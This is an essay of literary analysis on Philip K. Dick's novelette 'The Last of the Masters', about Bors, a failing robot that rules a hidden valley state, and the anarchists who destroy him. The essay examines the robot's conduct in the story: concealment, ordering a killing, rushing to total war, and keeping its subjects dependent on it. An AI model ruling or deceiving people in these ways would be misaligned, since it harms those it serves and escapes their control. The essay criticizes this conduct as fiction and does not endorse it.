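# Philip K. Dick's "The Last of the Masters" (1954) and robot government

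## What happens in the story, and how did it reach readers?

"The Last of the Masters" is a science fiction novelette by the American writer Philip K. Dick. A small magazine, *Orbit Science Fiction*, published it at the end of 1954. The story takes place in an unspecified year, two centuries after anarchists overthrew the world's governments. Only one state escaped, a country hidden in a mountain valley and ruled by an old, failing robot named Bors. Three members of the Anarchist League, a worldwide body that patrols on foot to stop any government from forming again, have heard rumors of this state and come looking for it.

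Dick wrote "The Last of the Masters" near the start of his career, well before the novels that made him a major figure in science fiction. His first published story in the genre, "Beyond Lies the Wub", appeared in *Planet Stories* in July 1952, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Dick, Philip K*. A year later he was 24 and sending his agent about a story a week.

### The plot

The story opens with Bors regaining consciousness after a routine maintenance check. He is a government integration robot, a machine built to coordinate a whole government. The old states relied on such machines, and the anarchists destroyed all of them except him. Fowler, the mechanic who looks after his body, tells him that his legs no longer work, that his motor system will be past repair within months, and that he will be completely paralyzed within a year. Only his five synapse coils have not begun to degrade. These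 memory units hold the last records of advanced science and technology, and nobody alive has the skill or the parts to make new ones. Bors is distressed as much for the knowledge as for himself, since he believes that it will die with him. Fowler then gets him back to work, because the valley cannot run without him.

Two of the humans who serve Bors matter to the plot. Peter Green, an assistant, is sincerely loyal and is one of the few people allowed near the robot's body while it lies unconscious for repairs. Bors increasingly distrusts him anyway and confides in Fowler instead, a mistake that leads to Bors's death. Fowler pretends to be loyal but has come to think that the society has gone stale, that its ruler is becoming unbalanced, and that there is something wrong with people spending their lives serving a machine.

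The scene then shifts to the three travelers from the League: Edward Tolby, who leads them, his daughter Silvia, and their friend Robert Penn. Dick leaves Silvia's age vague; she could be in her teens or a little older. The League lives in camps scattered across the countryside, and people recognize its members by their "ironite staffs", metal walking sticks that they train to use as weapons. Dick describes these walking anarchists as "the world's protection agency", and he originally titled the story "Protection Agency".

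On the way to the valley, the three stop at Fairfax, a small country town. Machines from the age of governments lie rotting there, and none of the townspeople can repair or copy them. Everywhere outside the valley, people farm much as they did before industry, among the remains of technology they no longer understand. The townspeople are excited to see strangers, especially League members, and crowd round to ask how the League began. Tolby is happy to answer.

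In Tolby's telling, the revolt started in Europe, where uprisings brought down one national government after another. France then went a month without a government. Millions of people joined the movement, by now openly anarchist, and it went on to disarm the nuclear powers. Wherever a seat of government fell, the rebels burned its records and smashed its integration robots. Tolby dwells on the burning of buildings, papers and billions of microfilms: "Great bonfires that burned for weeks." He says "we pulled down the governments that day", though the people who did it have been dead for generations. He speaks as a believer reciting a founding legend, and Dick provides no neutral account to compare with his. Tolby doesn't connect the bonfires with the broken machines lying around his audience, but the revolt that freed these people also destroyed much of the science and industry that had kept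 such machines working.

One of the listeners, a local woman, invites the three to her home. She is a spy for the valley, with orders to kill them. Her attempt goes wrong, killing both her and Penn and leaving Silvia badly hurt and unconscious. (The cast list in The World Dick Made's *The Last of the Masters*, a short guide on a website about Dick's fiction, names two attackers, Laura and Pete Davis, who give their lives in the attempt.) Tolby comes round almost unharmed, just as a scouting patrol of the valley's soldiers arrives. He fights back, and the soldiers panic and retreat, taking Silvia prisoner. Tolby finds new weapons and goes after her.

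When Bors hears that one of the three has escaped, he assumes the man will run to the League and tell the world where the valley is. He prepares for total war, drawing up plans to turn the economy over to the military, and the army begins to mobilize. But Tolby has not gone to anyone for help. He is making his own way into the valley to free his daughter and kill Bors. Much of the tension in the second half comes from the state arming itself against an invasion when only one man is coming.

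Meanwhile Bors questions Silvia in her hospital room and tells her his side of Tolby's history. He survived the revolt by luck, because he had been damaged and was in transit for repairs when the rebels came for the robots. He went into hiding and later built his state inside the ring of hills. His calm about the war he is about to start strikes Silvia more than his escape does. She tells him that he doesn't understand people and can't feel empathy: "You're nothing but a mechanical computer." Then she attacks him and tries to escape, but the guards overpower her.

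Tolby gets past the mobilizing army by killing some soldiers and outwitting others, which is not very difficult because none of them has seen combat. At the government center he runs into Fowler, who could raise the alarm but instead lets him know that he too wants the government to end, and urges him on. Tolby reaches Bors and kills him.

People in the building immediately fall into hysteria and grief, and Dick implies that the collapse spreads from the city to the troops in the hills, who start to desert. No one is left to guard Silvia, so she and her father find each other. Fowler recovers three of the five synapse coils from the robot's remains and keeps them, without telling the anarchists, "just in case the times change".

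Published summaries disagree about the last scene. In the account at The World Dick Made, three anarchists confront Bors, "who then self destructs". Hazel Pierce, in a passage of her 1982 reader's guide to Dick that the bibliographic page *The Last Of The Masters* reproduces, writes that the anarchists break the robot up "beyond all salvage" while one of the valley's servicemen pockets a single "memory chip". Both are inexact. Penn is dead and Silvia is under guard by this point, so only one anarchist can be in the room, and if Bors were really beyond all salvage, there would be nothing for Fowler to take. But Pierce is right on the main point, that an anarchist kills Bors. This affects how one reads the story, because a ruler who destroys himself might be conceding the argument or sparing his people a war, whereas Bors is still mobilizing when he dies.

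### From manuscript to print

The Scott Meredith Literary Agency, which represented Dick, received "Protection Agency" on July 15, 1953, a week after "The Turning Wheel" and six days before "The Father-Thing". SF Encyclopedia dates the writing of his first science fiction novels to the same year. The story is a novelette, longer than an ordinary magazine story and much shorter than a novel. An unabridged recording, which AudiobooksNow's *The Last of the Masters* dates to August 2025, runs for an hour and fourteen minutes.

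The story took about sixteen months to reach print. It appeared under its new title in *Orbit Science Fiction* no. 5, dated November/December 1954, which was the magazine's last issue. The Hanro Corporation published the magazine and Donald A. Wollheim edited it. Its readers already knew Dick from "Adjustment Team", which had appeared in the September/October issue. The cover of no. 5 advertised "The Last of the Masters" and listed Dick among the prominent contributors, with August Derleth, Gordon R. Dickson and Chad Oliver.

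For the next quarter of a century the story was hard to find. The Australian firm Jubilee Publications reprinted it in March 1958 in *Space Station 42 and Other Stories*, part of its Satellite Series. Nobody reprinted it again until 1980, when Mark Hurst included it in *The Golden Man*, a Berkley paperback of Dick's older stories. Dick wrote notes for that book, and his short comment on the story (the 1980 note, from here on) is the only thing he ever wrote about it. In it he said he could trust a robot as a leader.

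Dick died in March 1982, a few months before the release of *Blade Runner*, the first of many films from his fiction, and publishers soon began to collect his early work in earnest. Patricia Warrick included the story in *Robots, Androids, and Mechanical Oddities* in 1984. In 1987 it appeared in *The Father-Thing*, the third volume of the *Collected Stories*. Risingshadow's contents list for that volume places it between "The Turning Wheel" and "The Father-Thing", its neighbors from July 1953. The titles of later editions can confuse readers looking for the story, and SF Encyclopedia, which lists all the variants, calls them "singularly unhelpful". Citadel Twilight reissued an expanded version of the third volume in 1991 as *Second Variety*, which had been the title of the second volume in 1987. A further revision became *The Philip K. Dick Reader* in 1997.

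More recently, the story has come out as a short standalone book. Author Wars' *The Last of the Masters* lists two paperbacks from 2013, one of 42 pages and one of 54, and an ebook from 2016.

The story's copyright status is disputed. In *The Last Of The Masters by Philip K. Dick is PUBLIC DOMAIN*, Jesse Willis argues that the story is in the public domain in the United States because nobody properly renewed the copyright in its 28th year. A renewal exists, but Willis calls it false because it lists the first publication as the November 1955 issue of *Imaginative Tales*, which does not contain the story.

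### Early reception

Critics gave the story little attention before 1980. This is weak evidence that they thought it was poor, because until then readers could find it only in the final issue of a magazine or in an Australian paperback.

The first notable response was negative. The science fiction novelist Thomas M. Disch reviewed *The Golden Man* in "Fluff and Fizzles", a 1980 essay in *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction*. He admired several of the stories and called buying a copy a "categorical imperative", but he thought most of the contents were "turkeys" and gave "The Last of the Masters" as one example. He described it as "a hyperkinetic foray into hairy-chested-style hugger-mugger" and mocked the "action-packed denouement", in which Tolby storms the government center, as "bogus machismo".

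Disch's gibes are all aimed at Tolby's half of the story, and it is hard to say he was wrong about it. A lone father fights his way past an army to rescue his daughter and kill the tyrant, and the army then falls apart. This was stock material for the magazines of 1954. Disch later wrote the introduction to the fifth volume of the *Collected Stories*, so a general dislike of Dick doesn't explain his verdict. But his gibes don't apply to the scenes inside the valley, where a paralyzed machine tries to hold a country together and confides in the one man who wants him gone.

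## How does Bors govern, and why can his state not last?

Bors governs by making nearly every decision himself. He plans the valley's economy, deciding what goods to produce and who produces them, and he also makes the laws and heads the army. Dick describes the result as "an accurate and detailed reproduction of a society two centuries gone". Bors is a dictator, but he means well. He judges policies by their overall good and their efficiency, and he sees himself as the guardian of what remains of human science.

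### One morning's work

The opening scene shows this in practice. Bors wakes able to see and hear but not to move or feel, because the mechanics have not yet reconnected his body. Green, who is tidying the room, cheerfully tells him about the bills to sign, the decisions to make and the visitors waiting from the remote sectors. The mechanics arrive late. Fowler explains that the traffic signals have failed again and says he wishes Bors would change the law. That law, which only Bors can change, is part of the reason the mechanics are late to reconnect him.

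Fowler, his colleague McLean and the rest of the crew turn Bors over, connect the missing parts and send a current through him, and he can feel his arms again. He is a pitted, corroded machine, and two men have to carry him to a service truck, but he is already giving orders before they lift him. He wants the research program on heavy metals to go faster, and he may move some workers to the generators before the water level drops. He complains that everything starts falling apart "as soon as I turn my back". This seems literally true, since the people who have come to see him can do nothing about their problems until he arrives.

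Dick writes that Bors has crept back to consciousness like this eight thousand times, which averages about once every nine days over two centuries. The returns have become harder and harder. Each time, the valley's absolute ruler has lain helpless in front of a few mechanics. Any of them could have ended his rule by leaving a wire loose, but in two hundred years none did. That morning, Green tells Bors that he has to be all right, because the valley could not survive without him. This belief explains the mechanics' restraint better than fear of punishment does, though fear may have played some part.

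Bors therefore depends on people to maintain his body, and they depend on him for almost everything else. The mechanics must have trained successors several times over, since no human crew could have looked after him for two centuries, but Bors has not taught his own work to anyone.

### From worn legs to total war

That morning, Fowler reports that his crew has worked all night and patched Bors's motor system well enough to last a few more months. They can weld in new wiring and relays but can't replace the basic units, so Bors will soon lose the use of his arms, as he already has his legs.

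Fowler tells Bors that even when he is fully paralyzed, he will still be able to see, hear, think and broadcast. His staff already carry him to work, so he could presumably go on giving orders without the use of his arms. But he would be unable to defend himself against the people who look after him. That may be one reason he trusts them less as his body gets worse, although Dick doesn't say so.

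The opening scene also hints at why Bors distrusts Green and not Fowler. Fowler gives him the bad news bluntly, as Bors prefers, and Bors thanks him for it, while Green fusses and reassures. Bors could easily mistake bluntness for loyalty, but Fowler can be honest about a worn-out motor and still want the machine gone. Bors even tells him why the valley needs its ruler: "I'm the only one who knows how to maintain a planned society". Bors presumably means this as a reason to keep him alive, but Fowler can also take it as a sign that Bors's death alone would end the whole society.

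The valley's defenses are just as fragile. For two centuries Bors has relied mainly on the outside world not knowing where he is. When Tolby escapes, Bors concludes that the secret is out. This is plausible, because a League member who finds a government could be expected to report it. But Bors has no evidence that Tolby has told anybody, and he commits the whole economy to war on a guess. If other people in the valley had controlled some of its resources, they might have held them back until there was news of an invasion. Because Bors controls them all, his mistake commits the whole valley.

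Bors had predicted that without him the valley would collapse into "dust and ruins and weeds", and the aftermath of his death seems to prove him right. The grief and desertions begin at once, while the valley still has its machines, roads and trained workers, and long before any factory or generator could have failed for lack of instructions. The people there have lost the source of their orders and have had no practice in carrying on without them. Bors was right that he was indispensable, but he had two centuries to make the valley less dependent on him.

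### Was the valley dying anyway?

Hazel Pierce, in her 1982 reader's guide, thinks the state was doomed before the League found it. She describes a society "gradually breaking down of its own entropy". It has a disciplined economy with no market to supply and a trained army with no enemy to fight, and it exists only at the will of a deteriorating robot. She therefore calls the League's mission "an unnecessary move". The League has gloried for two hundred years in the destruction of all government, and now it sets out to destroy a remnant that was already dying. Pierce sees this as an example of "the paradoxical cast of human existence", which she considers a continuing concern of Dick's.

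The failing traffic signals, the lagging research and the state of Bors's legs all support her. Her point about the economy is more doubtful. The World Dick Made's guide, *The Last Of The Masters*, likewise describes the valley as a "productive (yet pointless?) closed system", but the question mark is justified. The valley has no outside customers, but its industries serve the people who live there, which is a reasonable purpose for an economy. It also lacks a market by design, because Bors does what a market would otherwise do.

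The claim that the army has no enemy is harder to accept. The League exists to destroy states like this one, and the army has fought no battles only because the League had not yet found it. "Well-trained" also does not seem quite the right description of soldiers who panic when one man fights back.

Whether the attack was unnecessary depends partly on how long the state would have lasted, and Dick leaves this uncertain. Bors might have governed for years after the paralysis, as long as the coils held out. But Fowler, who regularly repaired him, already wanted the government to end and could have destroyed him during any repair. He doesn't, and the crisis comes only when Tolby arrives.

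The mobilization is the best evidence for Pierce's view. The valley had hidden from the world for two centuries, and it mobilized for total war only after the League came looking for it. The League's mission came close to starting a war with a state whose ruler might soon have been unable to move. Bors shares the blame, because his agent tried to kill the League's three travelers before they reached the valley.

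### Why doesn't Bors teach anyone?

Pierce explains the decline mainly by age, but an aging ruler is fatal to a state only if nobody can take over from him. The valley's mechanics have also grown old and died, and their trade has survived because they passed it on. In *The Short Stories*, a chapter of his book on Dick and the postmodern, Christopher Palmer (2003) finds it unclear why Bors neither copies himself nor educates his human servants, and concludes that "it is simply a given that he is sterile". The old civilization was one of production, and under Bors it "can do no more than maintain itself".

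Palmer also finds sterility in other works by Dick, including the stories "The Gun" and "Second Variety" and the novel *The Penultimate Truth*, in which people, and sometimes the earth itself, have become barren. He connects this sterility with a protest against mass reproduction. A system that endlessly makes copies takes power away from consumers and even technicians, because it leaves them "dependent on a process of which they have become entirely ignorant". The copies are also worth less than the originals, since Dick, in Palmer's reading, believes that a thing must be individual in some way to be real. The valley fits this reading very well, because it is itself a copy and its people depend on knowledge that none of them has learned.

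Some details fit less well. Bors is trying to do more than maintain what he has, since he is pushing a research program, though it is behind schedule. His people aren't "entirely ignorant" either. Fowler's crew has the considerable skill needed to keep a two-hundred-year-old robot working with improvised parts. They lack the advanced science in the coils and any experience of running the whole state.

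Palmer also writes that the real enemy in these stories is overgrown technology, which becomes more dominant as the earth's resources run out. That fits "The Last of the Masters" rather poorly, because the land outside the valley still feeds people, the machines there are rusting, and the most advanced machine, inside the valley, is falling apart.

Dick partly answers Palmer's puzzle about copying. Bors can't make another Bors because nobody can make the coils. But Dick never explains why Bors could not have trained people to make them, given that he has the last records of advanced science, an industrial state and two centuries in which to do it.

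No such obstacle prevents Bors from teaching. He can speak, he has at least one devoted assistant, and a society that runs factories could surely print books. Yet he despairs that his knowledge will die with him and does nothing to pass it on. Dick doesn't state a reason. Palmer observes that the early stories are often parables or polemics, and a writer of parables can leave such inaction unexplained. But the text does suggest a couple of motives.

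Bors may have trained no successor in order to protect himself. He regularly lies unconscious in front of his mechanics, so he is safest if they can't replace him. This would be a sensible policy for a ruler as suspicious as Bors. But his distress over the possible loss of his knowledge seems sincere, which is hard to explain if he is withholding it on purpose, since he could then save it whenever he liked.

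The other motive is a low opinion of people. When Bors comes to in the opening scene, he is angry that the crew can't coordinate its work and put him together all at once, so he decides to reorganize its schedule himself. He sees things go wrong in his absence and concludes that he must do even more. It doesn't seem to occur to him that people who have never run anything might improve with practice. The text supports this explanation better than self-protection, and it allows his grief to be real. It also means that he largely caused the valley's helplessness, because people who had lived for generations under such a ruler would find it hard to manage alone, however capable they were at first.

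Bors taught nobody, so Fowler can save the old science only by saving the coils. Dick gives no sign that anyone left alive could build a machine to read them.

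## Does the story side with the anarchists or with the robot?

The anarchists win, and in principle Dick agrees with them. But he gives Bors a better case than magazine stories in 1954 usually gave tyrants, and he makes the League look rather like the governments it hunts. In the 1980 note he wrote that "an ambiguity hangs over the morality of this story".

### The case for the League

The League's best argument is that the governments were about to use their nuclear weapons when the rebels disarmed them. Readers in the 1950s would have found this plausible, since the United States had tested its first hydrogen bomb only eight months before Dick's agency received the manuscript. If this account is true, the revolt may have saved most of the people then alive, which would justify two centuries of plain farming.

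The account comes from the winners, though, and the reader can't check it. Bors's own conduct is better evidence because the story shows it directly. He has had two hundred years to think about why people destroyed the governments that machines like him served. Yet when he hears that one man has escaped, he prepares the only government left for total war, which supports the League's belief that governments make wars.

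Silvia makes a different argument when Bors questions her in the hospital. "You run all this," she says, "and you're incapable of empathy." She doesn't claim that the valley is poor or badly run. Bors judges policies by their overall good, and she has just watched him calmly apply that method to a war. She seems to be arguing that a ruler who can't feel what a death means to people will sacrifice lives too easily, however good his intentions.

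This is a strong objection to Bors, but it doesn't fully justify the League's ban on every government. Silvia's complaint is about a government run by a machine, so it wouldn't apply to a ruler who did understand people. To rule out all governments, she would need to add that governing millions of people makes anyone as detached as Bors, and she doesn't argue that. But she is a prisoner, and one of Bors's agents has just killed her friend, so nobody should expect a complete political theory from her.

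### The case for Bors

Bors argues that he keeps people out of misery. He tells one of his mechanics that without him there would be "dust and ruins and weeds", and the world outside the valley looks much like that. The people of Fairfax live among dead machines that they can't repair, while the valley has running generators and working factories. Silvia's recovery also supports his case. His agent nearly killed her, but she is recovering in a hospital, and nothing Dick shows of Fairfax suggests that the town could have treated her equally well.

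The length of time since the revolution also supports Bors's case. The people outside have had two hundred years to recover, roughly the time between the first practical steam engine and the airplane. They have old machines to take apart and study, yet they still farm as people did before industry. That is harder to excuse than a bad first decade. Perhaps serious industry needs large-scale coordination that the League would treat as a new government, in which case the League is keeping the world poor. Dick doesn't say so, but nothing in the story rules it out.

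At least one modern publisher has marketed the book from the robot's side. The description of one edition at Akademika, a Norwegian bookseller, presents humanity as "lost in a wasteland of stagnation" after the revolution and calls the valley a "final stronghold of order". "Wasteland" is too strong, because the farms outside the valley feed people and the inhabitants of Fairfax are lively enough to crowd round three strangers and question them about history.

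Bors also claims that if he fell, "the whole outside would come rushing in to take over". He is wrong about this, because the people outside are farmers who don't know where he is.

### Is the outside world poor because it has no government?

The contrast between Fairfax and the valley is a bad test of government against anarchy, because the two places also differ in scientific knowledge. The rebels burned the records when they abolished the governments, so Fairfax lost its science along with its rulers, and nobody can tell from its rusting machines which loss did the damage. The valley has both, since the only surviving store of advanced knowledge is in the synapse coils of its ruler, Bors. The valley's wealth may owe more to that knowledge than to Bors's planning.

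A fair comparison of anarchy and government would need a town with no government and a good technical library, or a state whose ruler knew no more science than the people of Fairfax do. Dick shows neither, though he comes close at the end, when the valley has just lost its government but still has its factories and trained workers. The story stops before showing what those people manage to do over the next ten years, which would be better evidence than anything Bors or Tolby says.

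The League is still partly to blame for the poverty outside. Tolby's predecessors chose to burn the records, and he still boasts about it. They could have smashed the integration robots and kept the libraries. They seem to have treated a government's files and a civilization's knowledge as the same thing, and their descendants suffer for it whenever a machine breaks. The poverty is therefore evidence against the way these anarchists made their revolution, but much weaker evidence about whether people can live well without a government.

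Bors shares the blame, because he could have undone some of the damage. For two hundred years he has kept the surviving science from the people beyond the hills. His secrecy is understandable, since sharing the science would have revealed where he was, and the League would have come to destroy him. But he can't fairly cite those people's ignorance as proof that they need him when he has helped keep them ignorant.

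### "The world's protection agency"

The League's own problem is that it is an organization. It has camps across the countryside, members everyone recognizes, weapons training and a worldwide mission, and it uses all of this to stop other people from organizing a government. Aaron Barlow, an English professor, points to "the contradictory nature of their organization" in *How Much Does Chaos Scare You?* (2005).

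Dick seems to have wanted readers to notice the phrase "Protection Agency," because he made it his title for the whole story. Its plain meaning is that the League protects people from governments, but governments also claim to provide protection, and gangsters sell it. Readers of the story under that title would have to decide which kind the League offers. The phrase could even describe the valley, where Bors protects his subjects from the outside and his knowledge from extinction. The published title drops these meanings and directs attention to Bors alone.

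The political philosopher Robert Nozick later raised the same concern in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined people without a state hiring "protective agencies" to defend their rights. He argued that one agency would come to dominate each territory, and that it would amount to a minimal state once it stopped others from enforcing justice in their own way. Unlike Nozick's agencies, the League is not hired by anyone, and it has no competitors and exists to prevent any from appearing.

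A defender of the League could answer that using force to prevent rule is different from ruling. The League enforces a single prohibition and doesn't plan Fairfax's harvest or decide what anyone produces. Its members travel on foot and fight with sticks, so they could hardly run the world even if they wanted to. The townspeople are also pleased to see them, which suggests they don't regard the League as an occupying army.

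This answer works well enough in Fairfax but not in the valley. The people there didn't ask for liberation, and many of them react to it with hysteria and grief. If everyone should be free to live without a ruler, it is not obvious why they shouldn't also be free to keep one, and the League doesn't allow that choice. The League could reply that the people in the valley never chose Bors in the first place. They were born under him, he alone can change the laws, and a state that depends on secrecy can't let its subjects come and go. I don't think either side can claim the valley's consent, since neither Bors nor Tolby ever asked for it.

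### What Dick and Barlow concluded

In the 1980 note, Dick asks whether we should have a leader or think for ourselves, and replies, "Obviously the latter, in principle." But he adds that there is sometimes "a gulf between what is theoretically right and that which is practical", and he calls Bors a leader "who should be dispensed with -- perhaps".

Dick accepts the anarchists' principle but doubts that people can always live by it. The valley is an awkward example of that doubt, because its robot ruler did much to keep people there from living by the principle, and he is useful only as long as they don't.

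The note may also be unreliable evidence about the story, because Dick wrote it about 25 years later and his views were not fixed. In his dissertation, *Reality, Religion, and Politics in the Fiction of Philip K. Dick*, Barlow says Dick liked to make blanket statements to interviewers and then contradict them. Dick told one interviewer, Charles Platt, that he was "inevitably persuaded by every argument that is brought to bear". But the note is more trustworthy than that remark suggests, because the ambiguity it describes is already in the 1954 text, most clearly in the last scene.

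Dick's politics don't settle the matter either. According to History News Network's *The Continuing Relevance of Philip K. Dick* (2013), he belonged to a left "of his own devising" and had "no use for authoritarian systems". Within a few weeks, the local Republicans and the Communist Party both threw him out of meetings for asking penetrating questions. Agranoff (2026) recalls in *Book Review* that Dick was angry when Disch called him a Marxist, and that he often pointed to his novel *The Man Who Japed* as an attack on Chinese communism. Given this record, he probably didn't write the story simply to promote the League or Bors.

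Barlow's 2005 book contains the most careful reading of the story's politics. Writing in the years after the September 11 attacks, he sets Dick against the neoconservatives who had become influential under George W. Bush. In Barlow's view, Dick thought elites "both alien and dangerous" and wanted political debate to start from "the little person, the shopkeeper, the mechanic". Barlow finds three warnings in the early stories. People build institutions of power that then doom them. Rulers are bound to be paranoid, since "no elite can ever completely trust the people it governs". And somebody is always ready to sacrifice individuality for stability or survival, an attitude Dick considered about as dangerous as any.

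Barlow reads "The Last of the Masters" as Dick's recognition of "the problems at the other extreme", where there is too little government, rather than as another attack on rulers. He contrasts the "poor and dirty" world that the League patrols with the valley's opulence. The anarchists win, but Barlow argues that "Dick does not vindicate them". He credits the robot with a real achievement in the valley, even if it "had eventually gone too far".

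Barlow is right that winning doesn't vindicate the League. The outside world lost its science along with its governments, which, as already described, weakens his contrast between poverty and opulence. Bors fits Barlow's three warnings almost perfectly. Humans built him to run their governments, he suspects his most loyal assistant, and he has kept a whole population dependent for the sake of order. The story is closer to Dick's usual distrust of rulers than Barlow's contrast suggests, although this ruler is unusual in having done his subjects some real good.

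"Eventually" is also debatable, because it implies that Bors governed acceptably for a long time before he overreached, presumably when he mobilized for war. By then he had already sent an agent to murder three travelers, and he had been making everyone's decisions for two centuries. In his dissertation, Barlow says that Dick kept asking when acting in other people's best interests becomes an infringement of their rights. Bors arguably reached that point when he could have begun training people to govern and didn't, which must have been generations before Tolby was born.

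### How anarchist readers have placed it

Anarchists have made less of the story than one might expect. The podcast American Writers describes it as the only story in which Dick looked specifically at anarchism, although anarchist themes run throughout his work. Ben Beck covers it in his long annotated guide to science fiction of interest to anarchists, but it has never become one of their standard recommendations.

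In *Anarchist & Libertarian Socialist Societies in Utopian & Science Fiction*, Clore (2001) posted a list running from Rabelais to Iain Banks and asked what he had missed. Dick's story was not on it. The story is also missing from Anarchist Studies Network's *Science Fiction & Fantasy*, which borrows many of its comments from Beck. The network's list is meant for fiction by anarchists, which may be why it omits Dick, but it includes Poul Anderson's "No Truce With Kings" (1963), which has a similar conflict. In Anderson's story, the earth's states have broken up into small feudal realms, and alien invaders try to bring civilization back to people who prefer the freedom to choose among several masters.

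Clore may have left the story off his list because he had not come across it. It was still fairly obscure, and he says he had not read most of the works he listed and relied on secondary sources. The League's use of force is probably not the reason, since he includes George Griffith's *The Angel of the Revolution* (1893), in which anarchists destroy the world's governments with bombs and then guard the new society from a hidden stronghold in Africa.

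Another explanation comes from a remark Clore made later in the same discussion. He argued that a successful anarchist society would have little conflict, and plots need conflict, so writers normally set sympathetic anarchists against an authoritarian society. Dick does this, and as a result much of the story takes place in the valley. He shows the anarchist society only through one country town and a speech about bonfires, so the reader sees very little of how people without a government settle a dispute or share out work.

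In 1954, the year of Dick's story, an anarchist reviewer praised a different work, Eric Frank Russell's "And Then There Were None", for making an anarchist society "not only attractive, but also eminently practical". Fifth Estate's *Anarchism & Science Fiction* (2024) calls Russell's story the nearest thing in science fiction to an anarchist utopia before Ursula K. Le Guin's *The Dispossessed* (1974). Its plot is nearly the reverse of Dick's, because an expedition sent to reclaim lost colonies arrives among people who live without rulers, and the reader sees how they do it. Dick's later doubt was about the practicality that the reviewer praised in Russell's society.

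James A. Donald, another participant in Clore's discussion, raised an objection to Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* that also applies to the League. The novel's narrator considers her society a true anarchy, yet she is one of a dozen or so people who can decide on war or peace, and the public has no part in it. Donald preferred a capitalist form of anarchism and was not a friendly reader of MacLeod. Still, the people of Fairfax are in much the same position as MacLeod's public. Three travelers pass through their town on the way to a confrontation that nearly starts a war, and Dick gives the townspeople no say in it.

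### Three coils

The story ends with Fowler, who helped bring down the government, secretly taking three of Bors's five memory units "just in case the times change". He wants to be rid of Bors without losing everything Bors knew. The rebels of two centuries earlier never distinguished between rulers and their knowledge, and on a hopeful reading Fowler is correcting their mistake.

His secrecy makes the scene less comfortable. He presumably hides the coils because he expects the anarchists to destroy them, as their predecessors destroyed the records. If so, he is already concealing something from his liberators very soon after being freed from Bors. He also replaces Bors as the sole keeper of the last advanced science, and nobody else knows he has it.

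A darker reading is that Fowler has saved the government itself. American Writers describes the story as exploring "the germ of the state", and the phrase suits the coils, which come from a machine built to run a state. Tolby describes the revolt as the event that ended government for good, but Fowler's remark about "the times" changing implies that the anarchists' victory could be temporary. He evidently thinks that two hundred years of anarchy might come to an end, as the age of governments did.

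Fowler is also a mechanic, the kind of person Barlow says Dick wanted politics to start from. He comes closer than Tolby or Bors to the position Dick took in 1980. He thinks for himself, as almost nobody around him does, and concludes that the leader must go. Then he keeps the coils in case doing without a leader proves impractical. They presumably hold both the science that Fairfax lacks and the methods Bors used to run the valley, and Dick doesn't say whether anyone could recover the science without the methods.

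## Why did Dick trust a robot as ruler?

In the 1980 note Dick calls Bors "the suffering servant, which is to say a form of Christ". The suffering servant, in the Book of Isaiah, is a man who bears the punishment for the wrongs of the people who despise him. Christians traditionally believe that he foretells Jesus. At the end of the note, which the bibliographic page *The Last Of The Masters* reprints in full, Dick says he would trust a robot but not an android. He suggests that this is because a robot "does not try to deceive you as to what it is".

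Bors's suffering and his openness about being a robot are separate reasons for trust. Few machines in fiction suffer as he does, but almost all robots are open about being robots, so Dick's remark about deception would justify trusting a great many of them.

### What Dick meant by an android

Science fiction writers usually use "android" for an artificial being that looks human. Dick (1975), in *Man, Android and Machine*, defines it as a thing "somehow generated to deceive us in a cruel way", so that we take it for one of ourselves. He excludes a sincere attempt to create a human being in a laboratory, however human the result looks, but includes some people, because a person without empathy "is the same as an android built so as to lack it". He judges a thing by its behavior, regardless of its origin or materials. If a machine interrupts its work to help you, he says, you will gratefully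 credit it with a humanity that nobody could find by tracing its circuits.

An android in this sense pretends to be human and doesn't care what happens to people. The 1980 note mentions only the pretence. This omission makes Bors look better, because he does much worse at caring about people than at being open about what he is.

Three years earlier, Dick had been less careful to distinguish androids from robots. In *The Android and The Human* (1972), a speech to a science fiction convention in Vancouver, he said he had written about "androids or robots" and that "the name doesn't matter", since he meant any artificial thing masquerading as a person. He had assumed that a machine with a decent purpose "would not need to so disguise itself". But he went on to call the theme obsolete. He now thought machines were in many ways already human and weren't trying to fool anyone. They were struggling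 with broken parts and lost power, much as people do. In the 1980 note, he returned to nearly the same reasoning he had dropped and used it to explain Bors.

The speech also makes Dick's trust in the robot that rules the valley more surprising. He said that even the basest human schemes were "preferable to the most exalted tropisms of machines" (a tropism is an automatic response). He recalled a Ray Bradbury story in which a frightened man finds that the police car following him has no driver. The empty seat horrified Dick, and he wanted to be sure that "one of us sits in the driver's seat".

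Dick wrote the story in 1953, about twenty years before both essays, so they are better evidence of what he meant in the note than of what he intended when he invented Bors. Barlow (1991), in *Victimized Victimizers*, observes that Dick was not yet using the word "android" in his early story "Progeny", although its robots look exactly like humans. Dick therefore probably didn't deliberately choose to make Bors a robot rather than an android.

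The fear behind the distinction is older than the word, though. In "Second Variety", which also dates from 1953, automated American factories build weapons that pass for wounded soldiers, small boys with teddy bears, and a woman named Tasso. An American officer trusts Tasso because she has saved his life, and he sends her to a secret moon base to bring help before he discovers that she is one of the weapons. Nobody could mistake Bors for a human.

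### What Bors hides

Everyone in the valley knows that a machine governs them, which helps them judge it for what it is. Fowler can see that his ruler is an old robot that is wearing out, whereas the officer in "Second Variety" misjudges Tasso, also a robot, because he takes her for a brave woman.

But Bors deserves little credit for it, because his body could not pass for human even if he wanted it to. The note also covers only one kind of honesty. Bors tells the truth about what he is, but he hides a whole country and employs spies who lie about who they are. In 1975 Dick described androids as creatures "which smile as they reach out to shake hands" and whose handshake is deadly. That description fits one of Bors's human spies, the woman who invited Tolby's party home, far better than it fits Bors.

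Dick also gave a reason to distrust appearances. He wrote in the 1975 essay that his theme for years had been "The devil has a metal face", but he now thought he might have been frightened by a mask. In his example, the Greek statesman Pericles wore a grim war-mask over an ordinary human face, and a harmless moth has markings that scare off predators. If a kind creature can look terrible, Dick reasoned, a killer can look gentle, and "in neither case can we go on surface appearance". Bors's metal body is therefore no evidence of either bad or good intentions, and people who know that their ruler is a robot still have to find out how he will treat them.

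Trusting a ruler, human or robot, is also risky. In *Controlling Worlds And Fictions*, Barlow finds in Dick's fiction the lesson that trust "can lead to power on the part of the one trusted". The people of the valley give Bors this power by leaving every decision to him, and Bors gives it to Fowler, whom he trusts and who lets the assassin through.

### "You're incapable of empathy"

Silvia's accusation in the hospital concerns the part of Dick's definition that the note leaves out. In *Mind in Motion* (1987), Patricia Warrick treats the "power of empathy" as a theme of all Dick's fiction and as the "key element defining the authentic human being", and she uses Silvia's outburst as an example. If Silvia is right, Bors resembles an android in everything except the disguise, and it is hard to see why Dick would trust him.

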